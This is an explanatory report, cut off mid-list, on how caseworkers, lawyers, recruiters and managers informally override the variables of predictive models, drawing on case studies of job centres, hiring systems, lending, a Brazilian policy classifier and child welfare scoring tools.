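# How non-technical staff informally override the variables of predictive models at work

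## What is a variable override?

A variable override is a decision by staff with no technical training to put a variable into a predictive model, or leave it out, when the data alone would favour the opposite. Organisations use predictive models to estimate things they cannot yet know about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, a student will drop out or a patient will fall seriously ill. A model makes its estimate from a list of facts about each case, such as age or income. Each fact is a variable (statisticians also say "predictor", and computer scientists "feature"). Data scientists build the models, but caseworkers, recruiters, managers and in-house lawyers often have a say in which variables go in. They may decide in a meeting or at a keyboard without writing anything down.

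### How a model turns variables into a score

In an invented example, a job centre wants to predict, on the day someone registers as unemployed, whether that person will still be out of work a year later. It has the records of 10,000 people who registered in earlier years. Each record contains five variables (age, years of education, months since the last job, past missed appointments at the centre, and postcode) and whether the person was still unemployed after twelve months. To fit a predictive model, an analyst runs a program that searches for the weights on the five variables that bring the predictions as close as possible to the recorded outcomes.

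One common kind of model, logistic regression, adds up the weighted variables and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose the fitting produces this:

$$z = -2.2 + 0.02(\text{age}-40) - 0.10(\text{education}-12) + 0.05(\text{months}) + 0.30(\text{missed}) + 0.40(\text{postcode})$$

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Postcode counts as 1 in districts with high unemployment and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a 50-year-old woman with ten years of education registers. She last worked six months ago, has missed two appointments and lives in a high-unemployment district. Her sum *z* is −0.5, so her score, the probability *p*, is about 38%. If the centre offers coaching to everyone who scores above 30%, she gets a place.

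Then a manager, who may well mean it as a kindness, says that missed appointments shouldn't count against people. Deleting that term lowers the woman's sum to −1.1 and her score to 25%, so she gets no coaching.

In practice the analyst would refit the model without the variable, and the other weights would change, because variables share information. If people in the outlying districts miss more appointments because the buses are bad, postcode already carries some of the information in missed appointments, and the refitted model will probably give postcode more weight. A proxy is a variable that carries much of the information in another, so deleting a variable does not remove its influence if a proxy for it remains. How much accuracy the model loses therefore depends on how much of the deleted variable's information the remaining variables carry.

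Real employment services build models like this. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) distinguishes three ways of identifying jobseekers at risk: a caseworker's judgement, fixed rules, and statistical profiling, in which a model learns from historical labour market records. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses German administrative records on 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. About 15% of those spells lasted more than a year, the German legal threshold for long-term unemployment.

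That 15% shows why accuracy needs some care. Accuracy, in the sense that matters for overrides, is how closely a model's predictions match the outcomes in cases that played no part in fitting it. The obvious measure is the share of correct answers, but a program that answered "no" for every German jobseeker would be right about 85% of the time and useless. Researchers mostly report one of two other figures:

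- Explained variance, or R squared, is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for: 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 means perfect.
- The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not: 0.5 is a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Both figures depend on where the model is used. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. When outside researchers tested it, the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. A good figure also doesn't guarantee good decisions. The paper describes a large pilot that gave randomly chosen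 caseworkers a tool for picking the best labour market programme for each jobseeker, which the caseworkers largely ignored.

### What counts as an override, and what does not

A variable override is a person's decision to bar a model from using a variable, require the model to use it, or alter it, when the data alone would favour doing otherwise. The manager who removes missed appointments from a model is barring a variable. She would be requiring one if she insisted on keeping education in a model that predicts just as well without it, and altering one if she capped the count of missed appointments at one.

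Under the last clause of the definition, an instruction is an override only if an analyst with the same records, who cared only about accuracy on fresh cases, would have done something else. If the manager bans a variable that predicts nothing, such as the colour of the file, she has not overridden anything. Often nobody checks what the analyst would have done, so nobody knows whether the instruction was an override or made no difference. The answer also depends on what the model is meant to predict, because a variable can be useful for one target and worthless for another. Someone had to decide that the model should predict unemployment after twelve months, and some countries use a different cutoff.

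In credit scoring, "override" normally refers to an output override rather than a variable override. In an output override, a person departs from the model's score or recommendation in a single case. The Open Risk Manual defines an override as a manual intervention that overrules an automated decision, such as when a lender rejects a customer whom the system would accept. A caseworker at the job centre makes an output override when he sees a score of 12% and offers coaching anyway, because the client has just told him about a divorce. The model still uses the same five variables for every client, including this one.

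European banking guidelines make a similar distinction. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) lists overrides of a model's inputs separately from overrides of its outputs. The distinction matters because an output override is easy to see afterwards from the mismatch between the score and the decision, while a variable override leaves no such mismatch because the score already reflects the changed variable.

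Data scientists also often drop variables for statistical reasons. If half the job centre's files have no entry for education, the analyst may leave education out because too little data remains to be useful. Coron and Porcher (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction*, studied a large French telecommunications company that built two models for its human resources department. The data scientists there wanted variables that had few missing values and varied widely between people. If every employee speaks French, that variable doesn't help a model predict who needs which training course. Dropping a variable for reasons like these is not an override, because the decision is based on the data. But even a trained data scientist would be making an override if she dropped postcode because she found it distasteful.

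A legal ban also goes against the data, but the people who work with the model did not choose it. *Illinois the Latest State to Enact Legislation Regulating Employers’ Use of AI* (Pearlman, Slowik and Young) describes an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that the governor signed in August 2024. The amendment makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use zip codes (American postcodes) "as a proxy for protected classes". The legislative tracker Plural Policy gives January 1, 2026 as the effective date. An Illinois employer who deletes zip codes from a hiring model to comply with the amendment is following the legislature's public, written decision.

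The Illinois wording also shows where the line is hard to draw. It forbids zip codes as a proxy for protected classes, but it is unclear whether an employer may use them to estimate an applicant's commute. A careful company lawyer might advise leaving them out altogether, and the project team would then report that the law doesn't allow zip codes. Something similar happened at the French company. Its lawyers wanted gender left out of the models because French law prohibits gender discrimination. The data scientists answered that a model with access to gender could help correct biases already in the data. Human resources and the lawyers decided together to exclude gender and keep data collection to the strict minimum. Coron and Porcher observe that the lawyers would rather give up some effectiveness than use variables that might expose the company to legal claims.

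The definition splits such cases in two. Any restriction the law requires is a legal ban, and any restriction beyond that is a variable override, because the organisation could lawfully have done otherwise and somebody chose not to. In a real project, a lawyer gives both as a single instruction, and where the law is unsettled, even the lawyer can't say where the legal ban ends. It still seems right to count the extra caution as an override, because the organisation chose the size of the safety margin, though the phrase "legal says no" tends to hide that choice.

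### What makes an override informal

An override is informal when staff make it outside any written procedure that says who may decide, on what grounds and with what record. Some banking rules require a formal procedure. The Central Bank of Bahrain's rule for banks that rate borrowers with models (Thomson Reuters, *CA-5.8.39*) covers cases where staff have used their judgement to override the rating, excluded variables or altered inputs. Banks must name the people who approve such steps and track how the overridden cases turn out. European Union law, as the European Banking Authority (EBA) quotes it, also requires banks to document when staff may override inputs or outputs and who is responsible.

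The duties begin before the model runs. According to Better Regulation's *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters*, a bank that adds human judgement to a statistical model must analyse how the judgement affects the model's performance, justify it, and document the criteria, the rationale and the experts involved. By contrast, the job centre manager's remark about missed appointments has no named approver, test or documentation. The manager's decision may still be good, because informality concerns how people decide, and even a formal committee can approve a foolish exclusion with complete paperwork.

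### Where it can happen

Staff can override a variable at four points in the life of a model.

| Point | What staff do | At the invented job centre |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Tell the builders which variables to use, change or leave out | A manager rules out postcode at a planning meeting |
| Data entry | Choose what to put in a field, or leave it empty | A caseworker logs a missed appointment as "rescheduled" because the buses were on strike |
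| Use | Switch a variable off, or change how it counts, in the running tool | A team leader rescores parents returning from leave without "months since last job" |
| Revision | Ask for changes after seeing the model at work | After complaints, the director tells the supplier to drop missed appointments from next year's version |

A decision at the design stage affects every later case, whereas a changed entry affects only one. Many changed entries can still have a wide effect. If most caseworkers excuse appointments missed during a strike, the variable comes to mean something different from what its label suggests, and the analyst will fit the next model to data that includes those entries. A typing mistake is not an override, since nobody decided to change the entry.

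### The dispute over the "human in the loop"

Laws and policies on automated decisions often call for a "human in the loop", but people disagree about whom the phrase covers. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define such a person as "an individual who is involved in a single, particular decision" made together with an algorithm. They chose this definition because it matches how regulators tend to think, but they argue that it is misleading because a regulator who looks only at the moment of decision overlooks the people who chose the design, the training data and the question that the system answers. In their example, an elevator no longer has a human in the loop if its task is to move up and down, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor.

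Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow reading has a practical advantage, because a person handling a particular case is identifiable and a rule can be addressed to them. But the rules then apply to people who can change little. Crootof and colleagues cite Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 focuses on the last step of a process and can miss the automated steps that shaped it.

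In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) propose a broader definition. They point out that computer scientists use the term for people who help to train a model, while regulators use it for people who operate one. Each usage leaves out half of the process. Since people can affect the quality of decisions at any stage, Züger and colleagues apply the term to human roles and interactions at any point in the life of an automated decision system, provided that they significantly affect the quality of its decisions. This condition is meant to stop the term from covering everyone, though they concede that what counts as significant is open to debate.

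The researchers developed this concept while studying consumer lending in Germany, for loans of up to about one million euros. They held a roundtable with 13 experts, then 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, and the rest worked elsewhere, such as in debt counselling, at a credit bureau or at the financial supervisor. The researchers first looked for one person responding to one machine recommendation, but soon gave that up because several people shape each decision. Management sets the rules for assessing applications, and IT staff put them into code. A front-desk advisor helps the applicant fill in the fields. The system then shows a green, yellow or red light. Yellow cases go to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system.

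Some of the interviews describe people working around missing variables. One banker described parents on parental leave whose home loan went through because an employee said to do everything manually. Another described a man whose severance payment would comfortably last the ten months until his pension began. The system couldn't account for the payment and treated him as having no income. Employees' discretion could also hurt customers. An advisor recalled colleagues who turned down a sound business because another firm in its sector had once defaulted.

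The study provides limited evidence about variable overrides. The lending systems followed rules set by managers and had not learned from past cases, although several employees called them AI. The managers who chose the variables were therefore not overriding a fitted model. The team also relied on experts' accounts of their work and did not measure whether the exceptions led to better loans. The interviews do show that people far from an individual decision shape it, which makes the broad definition of a human in the loop more useful here. That definition includes anyone whose action affects what an automated decision system decides, such as the manager who removed a variable from all the scores. The narrow definition includes the job centre's caseworker when he clicks "accept" on a score, but excludes the manager.

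No single field studies what she did. Management scholars describe it as an ethical disagreement among the people who build an algorithm, bank supervisors as human judgement or an override of inputs, and scholars of public administration as the discretion of officials. Psychologists run experiments on whether people trust a model more after they have helped shape it. Liu and colleagues brought together computer scientists, statisticians, lawyers and social scientists to study automated decisions, but their framework has no separate name for the practice. The evidence is uneven as a result. Case studies can report who removed a variable and the reasons they gave, but seldom how the removal changed the predictions. Experiments can measure that change, but mostly with volunteers who will never meet the people being scored.

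## Who decides which variables go into a model while it is being built?

Data scientists write the code for a predictive model, but they depend on other staff for the records and for permission to use them, and often to judge whether the result is good enough. Kross and Guo (2021) interviewed ten data scientists in companies and universities about their work with clients, and divided that work into six stages, of which technical analysis is the fifth. Before that stage, a data scientist has to win the client's trust, learn the constraints of the client's organisation, agree with the client on the problem, and bridge the gap between data science and the client's field. Much of the choice of variables can therefore happen before anyone fits a model.

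Staff without technical training can admit or veto a variable at four steps of this work. At the invented job centre, the steps might go like this:

1. The analyst asks for data. The manager offers her the caseworkers' interview notes, which she hadn't known about, and tells her that nobody will release health records.
2. A lawyer approves the data. He strikes out nationality.
3. The staff review a first model. The manager sees the list of weights and objects to missed appointments.
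4. The analyst compares the model with human judgement. Caseworkers rate 200 clients by hand, and the analyst adjusts the variables until the scores agree better with the ratings.

Whether an analyst can measure the effect of a veto depends on when it is made. If a manager objects to the use of missed appointments after the model is built, the analyst can refit it without that variable and report the difference. If a lawyer rules out nationality beforehand, the analyst never gets the data and can't tell whether it would have helped.

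The fullest account of these steps concerns the French telecommunications company whose lawyers wanted gender left out of its models. The company, which Coron and Porcher call Digix, had about 90,000 employees and developed the two models in 2016 and 2017. One suggested short online courses to employees, and the other scored job applicants' CVs against the advertised job. One of the researchers was a project manager at Digix at the time. She led the course project and gathered material covertly while doing her job. The pair drew on her observations, more than 230 internal documents and interviews with two data scientists, one from each project.

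Outsiders rarely get to read the minutes of such meetings, but the researcher was describing decisions she had taken part in. The pair interviewed only the two data scientists, so the lawyers and personnel staff appear only through documents and her notes. The pair tried to gain some distance by starting the analysis after she had left the company.

### The data request

The data scientists at Digix wanted as many variables as possible, because it is hard to know beforehand which ones will improve a model. Asking for too many carries little risk for them, since with enough records a fitting program gives a useless variable a weight close to zero.

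The company lacked some of the data wanted for the model, including employees' individual skills and their opinions of the courses they had taken. The data scientists replaced the missing course ratings with a variable of their own. They assumed that employees who spent less than five minutes on a course disliked it, and that those who logged on several times liked it. An employee who closed a course after four minutes to answer the phone would therefore be counted as dissatisfied. Technical staff can also put guesses into a model, and a label like "satisfaction" makes those guesses hard to notice.

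The course project also asked employees for their consent, so each could keep their own record out of the model. The team emailed 10,000 employees about the experiment, and about 1,700 agreed to take part. These volunteers may have cared more about training than their colleagues did, in which case the model was built on data from an unusual group.

Job applicants had no such choice. Digix received more than 100,000 CVs a year for 6,000 to 10,000 advertised jobs. It explained the scoring to its recruiters but did not tell the applicants about it. The data scientists had only the text of the CVs and the advertisements, so they built a model that compares which words appear in each, how often and where. Every word is a variable in such a model. No committee could review them one by one, so vetoing a single field, such as gender, affects only a small part of what the model uses.

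### Approval of the data

The lawyers at Digix wanted the data for the course project to be named and justified before work began. In 2016 they drew up a file that gave the project's purpose, an experiment with automated emails suggesting online training. The file also listed the permitted categories of data: personnel number, data from the internal social network, training history, and administrative details such as profession and whether the person was a manager.

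The data scientists wanted to include variables by default and drop any that turned out to be useless, while the lawyers wanted someone to explain what each variable was for before it went in. Data scientists often can't do that, because they find out whether a variable helps by trying it.

The clearest disagreement was over gender. The data scientists claimed that including it could help correct bias. Coron and Porcher give no worked example, but suppose managers had sent fewer women than men on project management courses. A model that suggests courses taken by similar colleagues would repeat that pattern even without gender data, because job field and training history are partial proxies for gender. An analyst needs gender data to measure the difference in suggestions for men and women in the same jobs, and to correct it.

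The lawyers were worried about direct discrimination, in which a model treats two otherwise identical employees differently because one of them is a woman. Leaving gender out prevents that, so each side had a good answer to a different problem. The team could have measured each problem by fitting the model with and without gender and comparing the results for men and women. Coron and Porcher report no such test. Digix could also have kept gender out of the model and used it only to check the results, but that is hard to reconcile with the decision to collect the strict minimum of data.

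Personnel staff sided with the lawyers, on whom they relied to keep the company out of court. Excluding gender may not have been a variable override in the strict sense, because the data scientists defended including it mainly as a means to fairness. Nobody measured how much accuracy the model lost by excluding gender or by keeping data to a minimum. With so little data, the model couldn't suggest courses based on employees' qualifications or wishes, though gaps in the company's records may partly explain this.

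### Review of a first model

Staff can also narrow the choice of variables indirectly, by restricting the modelling method. Personnel staff at Digix insisted that employees should be able to understand how the models worked, so the data scientists chose relatively simple methods.

The course model combined three approaches. For employees with a long training history, it suggested courses that colleagues with similar histories had taken. For those with at least one past course, it could suggest others on the same theme. It matched employees with no history to colleagues with similar personnel data. A model that must be explained this briefly has little room for variables that help only in complicated combinations. According to Coron and Porcher, personnel staff put explanation first even where it meant giving up some performance, though nobody measured how much. The researchers also found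 it unclear whether understanding the models helped anyone make better decisions.

The team sent employees the suggestions in January 2017. When some complained on the internal social network that theirs were irrelevant, the team sent all participants a document explaining the three methods. Survey respondents were lukewarm about the relevance of the suggestions, and just over a third thought they would follow them. Employees also disliked getting so many courses in English, which they didn't speak well. The data scientists attributed the number of English courses to the catalogue, which was mostly in English. A variable for language skills might have let the model filter those courses out, but Digix lacked that sort of data. When anyone questioned the quality of the results, the data scientists replied that recipients made the final decision and should be responsible for it.

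The lawyers' objections had changed the data. The employees' complaints, which came after the model was finished, got them an explanation.

### Comparison with human judgement

In early 2017 Digix tested its CV model against its recruiters. For each job advertisement, the recruiters picked their top 20 CVs by hand and the data scientist compared them with the model's top 20. The two lists matched by 84%. The data scientist said that in every ten CVs, the recruiters kept one or two that the model discarded, a rate he called "socially acceptable". He couldn't really explain the differences, because the recruiters relied so much on intuition. The data scientists then went through CVs with the recruiters and adjusted the model by hand to better match the recruiters' preferences.

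When a model is tested by comparing its choices with recruiters' choices, the recruiters can decide which variables count without attending any meetings about them. Whatever they rely on becomes useful to the model, including things they couldn't name. If they favour graduates of a certain school, the school's name becomes a good predictor of their choices, whether or not its graduates do better work. A word that distinguishes good employees whom recruiters tend to overlook will seem worthless as a predictor.

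The 84% therefore measures how far the two lists agreed, not whether either contained the best candidates. The data scientist on the course project saw the problem with using human choices as the standard. He thought a recommendation was useful only if it found something people would have missed, and said there was no point in Amazon offering a sixth Beatles record to someone who had just bought five.

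A company can try to bypass its recruiters by training the model on employees who have done well. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, followed such an attempt at "MultiCo", their pseudonym for a European consumer goods multinational. More than 10,000 people a year applied for its 100 graduate trainee posts. The researchers spent 726 hours observing the work between October 2018 and April 2019 and held 50 formal and informal interviews with applicants, staff and employees of the software supplier.

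That supplier provided a set of computer games that measured traits such as assertiveness and the ability to switch between tasks. MultiCo's personnel team used appraisal scores to pick 40 top-performing employees and asked them to play the games. The model then scored each applicant by how closely his or her traits matched theirs. It therefore still relied on human judgement from the start, because a trait counted in an applicant's favour if it was typical of employees the company already rated highly.

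The supplier's software could assess more than 150 skills and traits, and the researchers report no argument over whether the model should use any particular one. People at MultiCo argued about these matters instead:

- Extraversion. In a pilot, the managers who assessed applicants tended to choose extraverts, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The personnel team took this as proof of bias and brought it up at every final selection panel. Forty people is a small group to draw that conclusion from.
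- Video interviews. The software could also score applicants' recorded answers. The personnel team judged that score unreliable and had its own staff rate the videos on a standard form.
- The cutoff. The data scientists calculated a fixed score below which the personnel team would reject applicants. Recruiters soon bent it for programmes that attracted few applicants, and for people who had missed it by a single point.
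- Rejected favourites. A sales manager was furious that he couldn't hire his own intern, who had scored 30%. The personnel team defended the rejection on grounds of consistency.

The personnel team won most of these disputes. It overruled the supplier on video and the sales manager on his intern, but senior managers still made the final choice among the applicants who got through. Some managers responded by looking for qualities that the games did not measure, so those qualities affected the decision without anyone changing the model.

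By spring 2019, it was known that applicants with match scores of 92% had received no offers, while a man who had accidentally bypassed the filter had received one despite a score that would have ruled him out. The personnel manager questioned whether the software worked, while the manager of the data team questioned the human assessors' judgment. Neither won the dispute. Comparing the software's scores with the assessors' decisions could show only that they disagreed. To find out which was right, MultiCo would have had to hire applicants favored by each and see how they performed.

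*Hiring Algorithms* is a short paper with preliminary findings, and most of the disputes it describes were over scores and cutoffs. Two years later, *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, gave the developers' perspective on building a hiring system for a large international organisation. The developers had set out to get the hiring experts "out the loop", because machine learning was promoted as a way to find things in the data that experts had missed. But the system also had to stay relevant to its users, and over two years the developers went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, ending with a practice that combined the two. Van den Broek and colleagues explain this as mutual learning, in which working closely with the technology made developers and experts reconsider how they arrived at what they knew.

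Van den Broek (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence at Work*, drew on three years of fieldwork with one supplier of hiring software and its main client. The two earlier papers probably come from the same project, so counting all three as one case is safer.

### Choosing the categories of a government classifier

*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) studies a choice about a model's output categories rather than its variables. Brazil's national participation platform holds more than 60,000 policy proposals from citizens, far more than officials can read, and a publicly funded team set out to sort them by theme automatically. The team's central problem was the list of themes. The case is relevant here because the same mix of officials, domain experts and engineers had to settle the matter, and the researchers counted how much of it anyone wrote down.

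The team began with a method that groups similar texts without needing a list of themes. Officials found it hard to say what they wanted until they saw results. A home-made dictionary of categories passed back and forth among the government body that had requested the platform, the developers and the moderators. When the dictionary seemed nearly finished, it was sent back with the comment "that's not at all what I want, from a business point of view".

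Adopting an existing government vocabulary let the project resume. Federal agencies already used its terms, so managers knew them, and the team could say where the themes came from. The director of the requesting body considered it the best available at the time, but not good, and criticised it as "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen". No interviewee reported checking the categories with citizens. The developers also limited each proposal to two themes for simplicity, although some belonged to three or four.

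Ferreira and colleagues used 43 documents from 15 months of the project to reconstruct 95 requirements and criteria, meaning any condition that the system had to meet before people would accept, integrate or use it. The team had formally recorded only 38 of them (40%) in a meeting note or a task description, and none of the 17 criteria for the project's success. Another group might have divided up the requirements differently and reached a different percentage. The lead researcher was also an engineer on the team and interviewed his own colleagues. Still, the requirements that nobody formally recorded included those that followed from the choice of vocabulary, the most consequential choice in the project.

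### Who held the veto, and what they wrote down

At Digix, the lawyers and personnel staff jointly held the veto over variables and used it before the data scientists had built anything. MultiCo's personnel team had a say in scores and cutoffs, but by then the traits had already come with the software. In Brazil, several groups could reject a list of categories but nobody had clear authority to approve one, which helps explain why a list from elsewhere in government was so welcome.

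Predictive accuracy rarely decided which variables went into a model. Digix's lawyers cited discrimination law, and its personnel staff wanted methods they could explain to employees. MultiCo's personnel team insisted on consistency but stopped doing so when it had posts to fill. The Brazilian officials needed categories with some official standing, and their director also opposed buying a ready-made commercial product, which pushed the developers towards building a small model of their own. The MultiCo team's distrust of the video score came closest to an objection based on accuracy.

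All three organisations were large and either gave researchers access or already employed them. A small firm that buys a finished model may go through none of these steps, and its staff may never see a list of variables.

Of the three, Digix seems to have kept the clearest record of what its model could use, since the legal file listed the permitted data. But the exclusion of gender was only partly formal, because Coron and Porcher describe no rule about who decides when lawyers and data scientists disagree, and no estimate of what the excluded variables would have contributed.

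In Brazil, Ferreira and colleagues traced all 33 requirements for what the system should do, and how well, to the earliest document that mentioned each. Technical staff wrote all of those documents. The researchers warn that their collection included no documents from the government side, and that the person who wrote down a requirement may not have thought of it. In interviews, a political scientist on the project and the director of the requesting body each remembered proposing the government vocabulary, which supports the warning.

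## How do staff change a model's variables once it is in use?

After the planning meetings, the staff who type in the data and read the scores still control much of what a model can use. They can leave information out of the record, enter it in a way that produces the score they want, or ignore the part of a score that they attribute to a variable they distrust. The example below shows how this might look at the invented job centre, which offers coaching to anyone who scores above 30%.

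| What the caseworker does | What the model receives | What a log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that a client smells of alcohol, and writes nothing | No sign of a drinking problem | Nothing |
| Adds a missed appointment that never happened, which lifts a man's score from 27% to 33% | A false count | An ordinary entry, plus the old value if the software keeps earlier versions |
| Sees a score of 38%, blames it on appointments missed because of the buses, and gives the coaching place to someone else | The true count | A high score and no coaching, without the reason |

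Strictly speaking, the caseworker in the last row makes an output override, since the model still uses missed appointments. But if she ignores them for every client, they more or less stop affecting her decisions, whatever their weight in the model.

### Keeping judgements off the record

Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *We Would Never Write That Down*, studied a large municipal job centre in Denmark's capital region that wanted to predict long-term unemployment. Two of the researchers spent four weeks there, spread over seven months between autumn 2018 and spring 2019. They observed and interviewed seven caseworkers. They usually followed each one for a day, then returned the next day to observe further and hold an interview of at least an hour. Only two of the seven were trained social workers. The others included a teacher, a sales manager and a substance abuse counsellor.

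Danish law gave the caseworkers two categories for the clients in the study. Clients in category 2.2 were ready to work, meaning they could take a full-time job within three months. They had to apply for at least two jobs a week or risk losing their benefits for a time. Clients in category 2.3 had problems beyond unemployment, such as mental illness or addiction, and faced fewer demands.

Caseworkers needed documents to put someone in the second group. Medical records could take months to arrive, and some clients had none because they wouldn't see a doctor. One caseworker told the researchers, "You have to be almost dead before you can become a 2.3". A client who had not worked for eight years still counted as ready to work.

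The caseworkers therefore made up finer categories of their own, including these:

- "Light" or "good" 2.2s could work. The group took in people who wanted a job, but also "the lazy" and those who tried to cheat.
- "Heavy" or "bad" 2.2s didn't really fit the official category. They had been at the centre for a long time, did not want to work, or smelled of alcohol.
- "Coming" 2.3s were waiting for their documents.
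- "Heavy" or "permanent" 2.3s included people with mental illness, addictions or a violent background, and also "those who complain".

These labels affected how caseworkers treated clients. One caseworker, who ran a course on job skills, invited only "the best 2.3s". Another had a "heavy" client, Lene (a pseudonym), who found it hard just to get up in the morning. The caseworker asked her for two applications over the next two weeks instead of the legally required four, and did not report her to the team that stops benefits.

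Colleagues passed the labels on by word of mouth and kept them out of the official record. They gave several reasons. Clients have a right to read their own files and would not want to find themselves described as "heavy". Managers or consultants might misunderstand a word that made sense among colleagues. People also change, and a label in a database is harder to drop than a spoken one. One caseworker had taken over a client whom a colleague called "aggressive" and did not find him aggressive at all.

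The planned prediction tool made the caseworkers even warier, because they feared it would spread the labels and keep them in use. They knew the tool would predict less well without their judgements, and they were happy with that.

Petersen and colleagues treat these as moral reasons, and most of them clearly are. Access to files is a less clear case, because a client who never sees the word "heavy" is spared an insult but can't dispute a label that may determine which courses he hears about.

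Meanwhile, computer scientists on the same research project were trying to use anonymised records to predict who would still be out of work after a year. They needed to know whether a case had ended with a job, but the most common recorded reason for leaving one of the two official groups was "other" or "change to other match group", which gave them almost no useful information.

Whether the caseworkers' silence amounts to a variable override depends on how well their judgements would have predicted unemployment, which nobody tested. The records may already contain good proxies for some of those judgements. For example, a record of eight years without a job is easy to find in a database and probably identifies many of the "heavy" clients. If so, the caseworkers' silence reduces the model's accuracy only slightly and protects clients less than they hope. The tool was also not yet running on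 real cases during the fieldwork, so the caseworkers were reacting to how they expected it to work.

### What a model learns from the gaps

Analysts are used to missing data, and gaps that arise by chance do limited harm. Suppose the invented job centre adds a yes-or-no field for drinking problems. Of 1,000 clients, 200 have a drinking problem, and 100 of those (50%) are still unemployed after a year, compared with 80 (10%) of the other 800. If a computer fault then erases the field for a random half of all clients, the analyst has fewer records to work with but will still find rates of about 50% and 10% in the rest.

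Now suppose that the computers work but the caseworkers dislike the field. They tick it only for clients they have more or less given up on, which is 80 of the 200 with a drinking problem. After a year, 64 of those 80 (80%) are still unemployed, compared with 36 of the other 120 (30%). In the records, those 120 look the same as the 800 clients without a drinking problem, and the combined group has an unemployment rate of about 13%.

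A model fitted to these records will associate a tick with an 80% risk, although the true rate among clients with a drinking problem is 50%, because the caseworkers tend to reserve the box for hopeless cases. If a conscientious new colleague ticks the box for every client who drinks too much, the model will badly overstate the risk for her clients as a group.

Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself or on something else that isn't in the records. In the example, it depends on the client's prospects and the caseworker's opinion of them. Common repairs, such as filling a gap with the average for similar clients, don't solve this because they assume that people with gaps resemble people without them after accounting for the recorded variables. More data of the same kind won't help either, because it would only give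 a more precise estimate of the caseworkers' habit.

*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* found a related mismatch in child welfare records, where scores from a risk assessment called WARM did not match what caseworkers had written about the risk in a family. Agencies often feed scores of this kind into newer, more complex algorithms. A model fitted to the scores would learn something different from a model fitted to the notes, though the mismatch doesn't prove that anyone withheld anything on purpose or that the notes were right.

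### Entering data to get a wanted score

Staff who have to fill in a field can still choose what to enter. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 20 employees of an American child welfare agency and observations of 55 of its meetings. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) is based on a two-year study of an agency that used the same tools. The two papers appear to come from the same fieldwork, so they are best counted as one case.

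The agency's caseworkers had to complete an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. They rated the child's recent behaviour and needs. Its designers meant CANS to help the people around a child share information and plan services, but the state also used the ratings to recommend mental health services, set the level of foster home the child should go to, and calculate foster parents' payments. CANS is a scoring formula rather than a model fitted to past cases, but the caseworkers were in much the same position as anyone who enters data into a model and has to work with the result.

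When foster parents thought a payment was too low, caseworkers learned to raise the child's scores until the formula produced a higher one. One supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child and now regarded that as their standard rate. Caseworkers went along partly because good foster homes were scarce and each move harms a child. The formula also reduced the payment when foster parents helped a child to settle down, because the next assessment showed fewer needs.

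Staff also changed scores for reasons other than money. One child fell into a severe depression every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to look after them. CANS covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the child's scores in advance. When the formula recommended a residential centre that had no room, staff altered the scores and placed the child in a foster or group home poorly equipped for them.

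The case of the child with yearly depression is the best argument for altered recording. The caseworkers knew something that would help anyone predict the child's needs, and because CANS had no field for it, they recorded it through the existing fields. A score raised to match last year's payment contains no information about the child, but the two kinds of alteration look alike in the database. Half of the interviewees said that new caseworkers learned to game the tool from colleagues and through experience, and Saxena and Guha add that they learned to do it without raising red flags. The log would contain a completed assessment and a payment that follows correctly from it. Anyone who later used those assessments to predict which children need therapy would be fitting a model partly to the results of pay negotiations.

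The agency's managers seem to have understood the problem. With a second tool, teams discussed and scored seven aspects of a child's situation. The managers refused to combine these scores into a single index because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to one number. The agency also linked the scores to case notes so that managers could see the context for each score.

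A tool that relies only on facts such as income, and leaves out ratings of behaviour, may not be any safer. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) analysed almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications. They found that loan officers whose incentives depended on the volume of lending significantly manipulated ratings, even where the bank computed those ratings from "hard" information alone. A bank has a better chance of catching this if its software stores every attempt at scoring an application rather than only the final version. An analyst can then look for applications in which the stated income changed between a failing score and a passing one.

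### Discounting a variable in one's head

Some models draw their data automatically from official databases, which leaves staff few fields to alter. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania introduced in 2016, takes hundreds of variables from administrative records. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, the tool gives the case a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be placed in care. A call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

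Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, and watched most of them at work. They saw 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and 14 decisions by supervisors. Staff regularly set aside variables that they believed had pushed a score up:

- Earlier reports about the same family raise the score. Screeners gave them little weight when they suspected that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite.
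- A parent had a criminal record but had stayed out of trouble for ten years. The screener judged the old offences irrelevant.
- A father's record seemed to have produced a high score, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff overrode the score.

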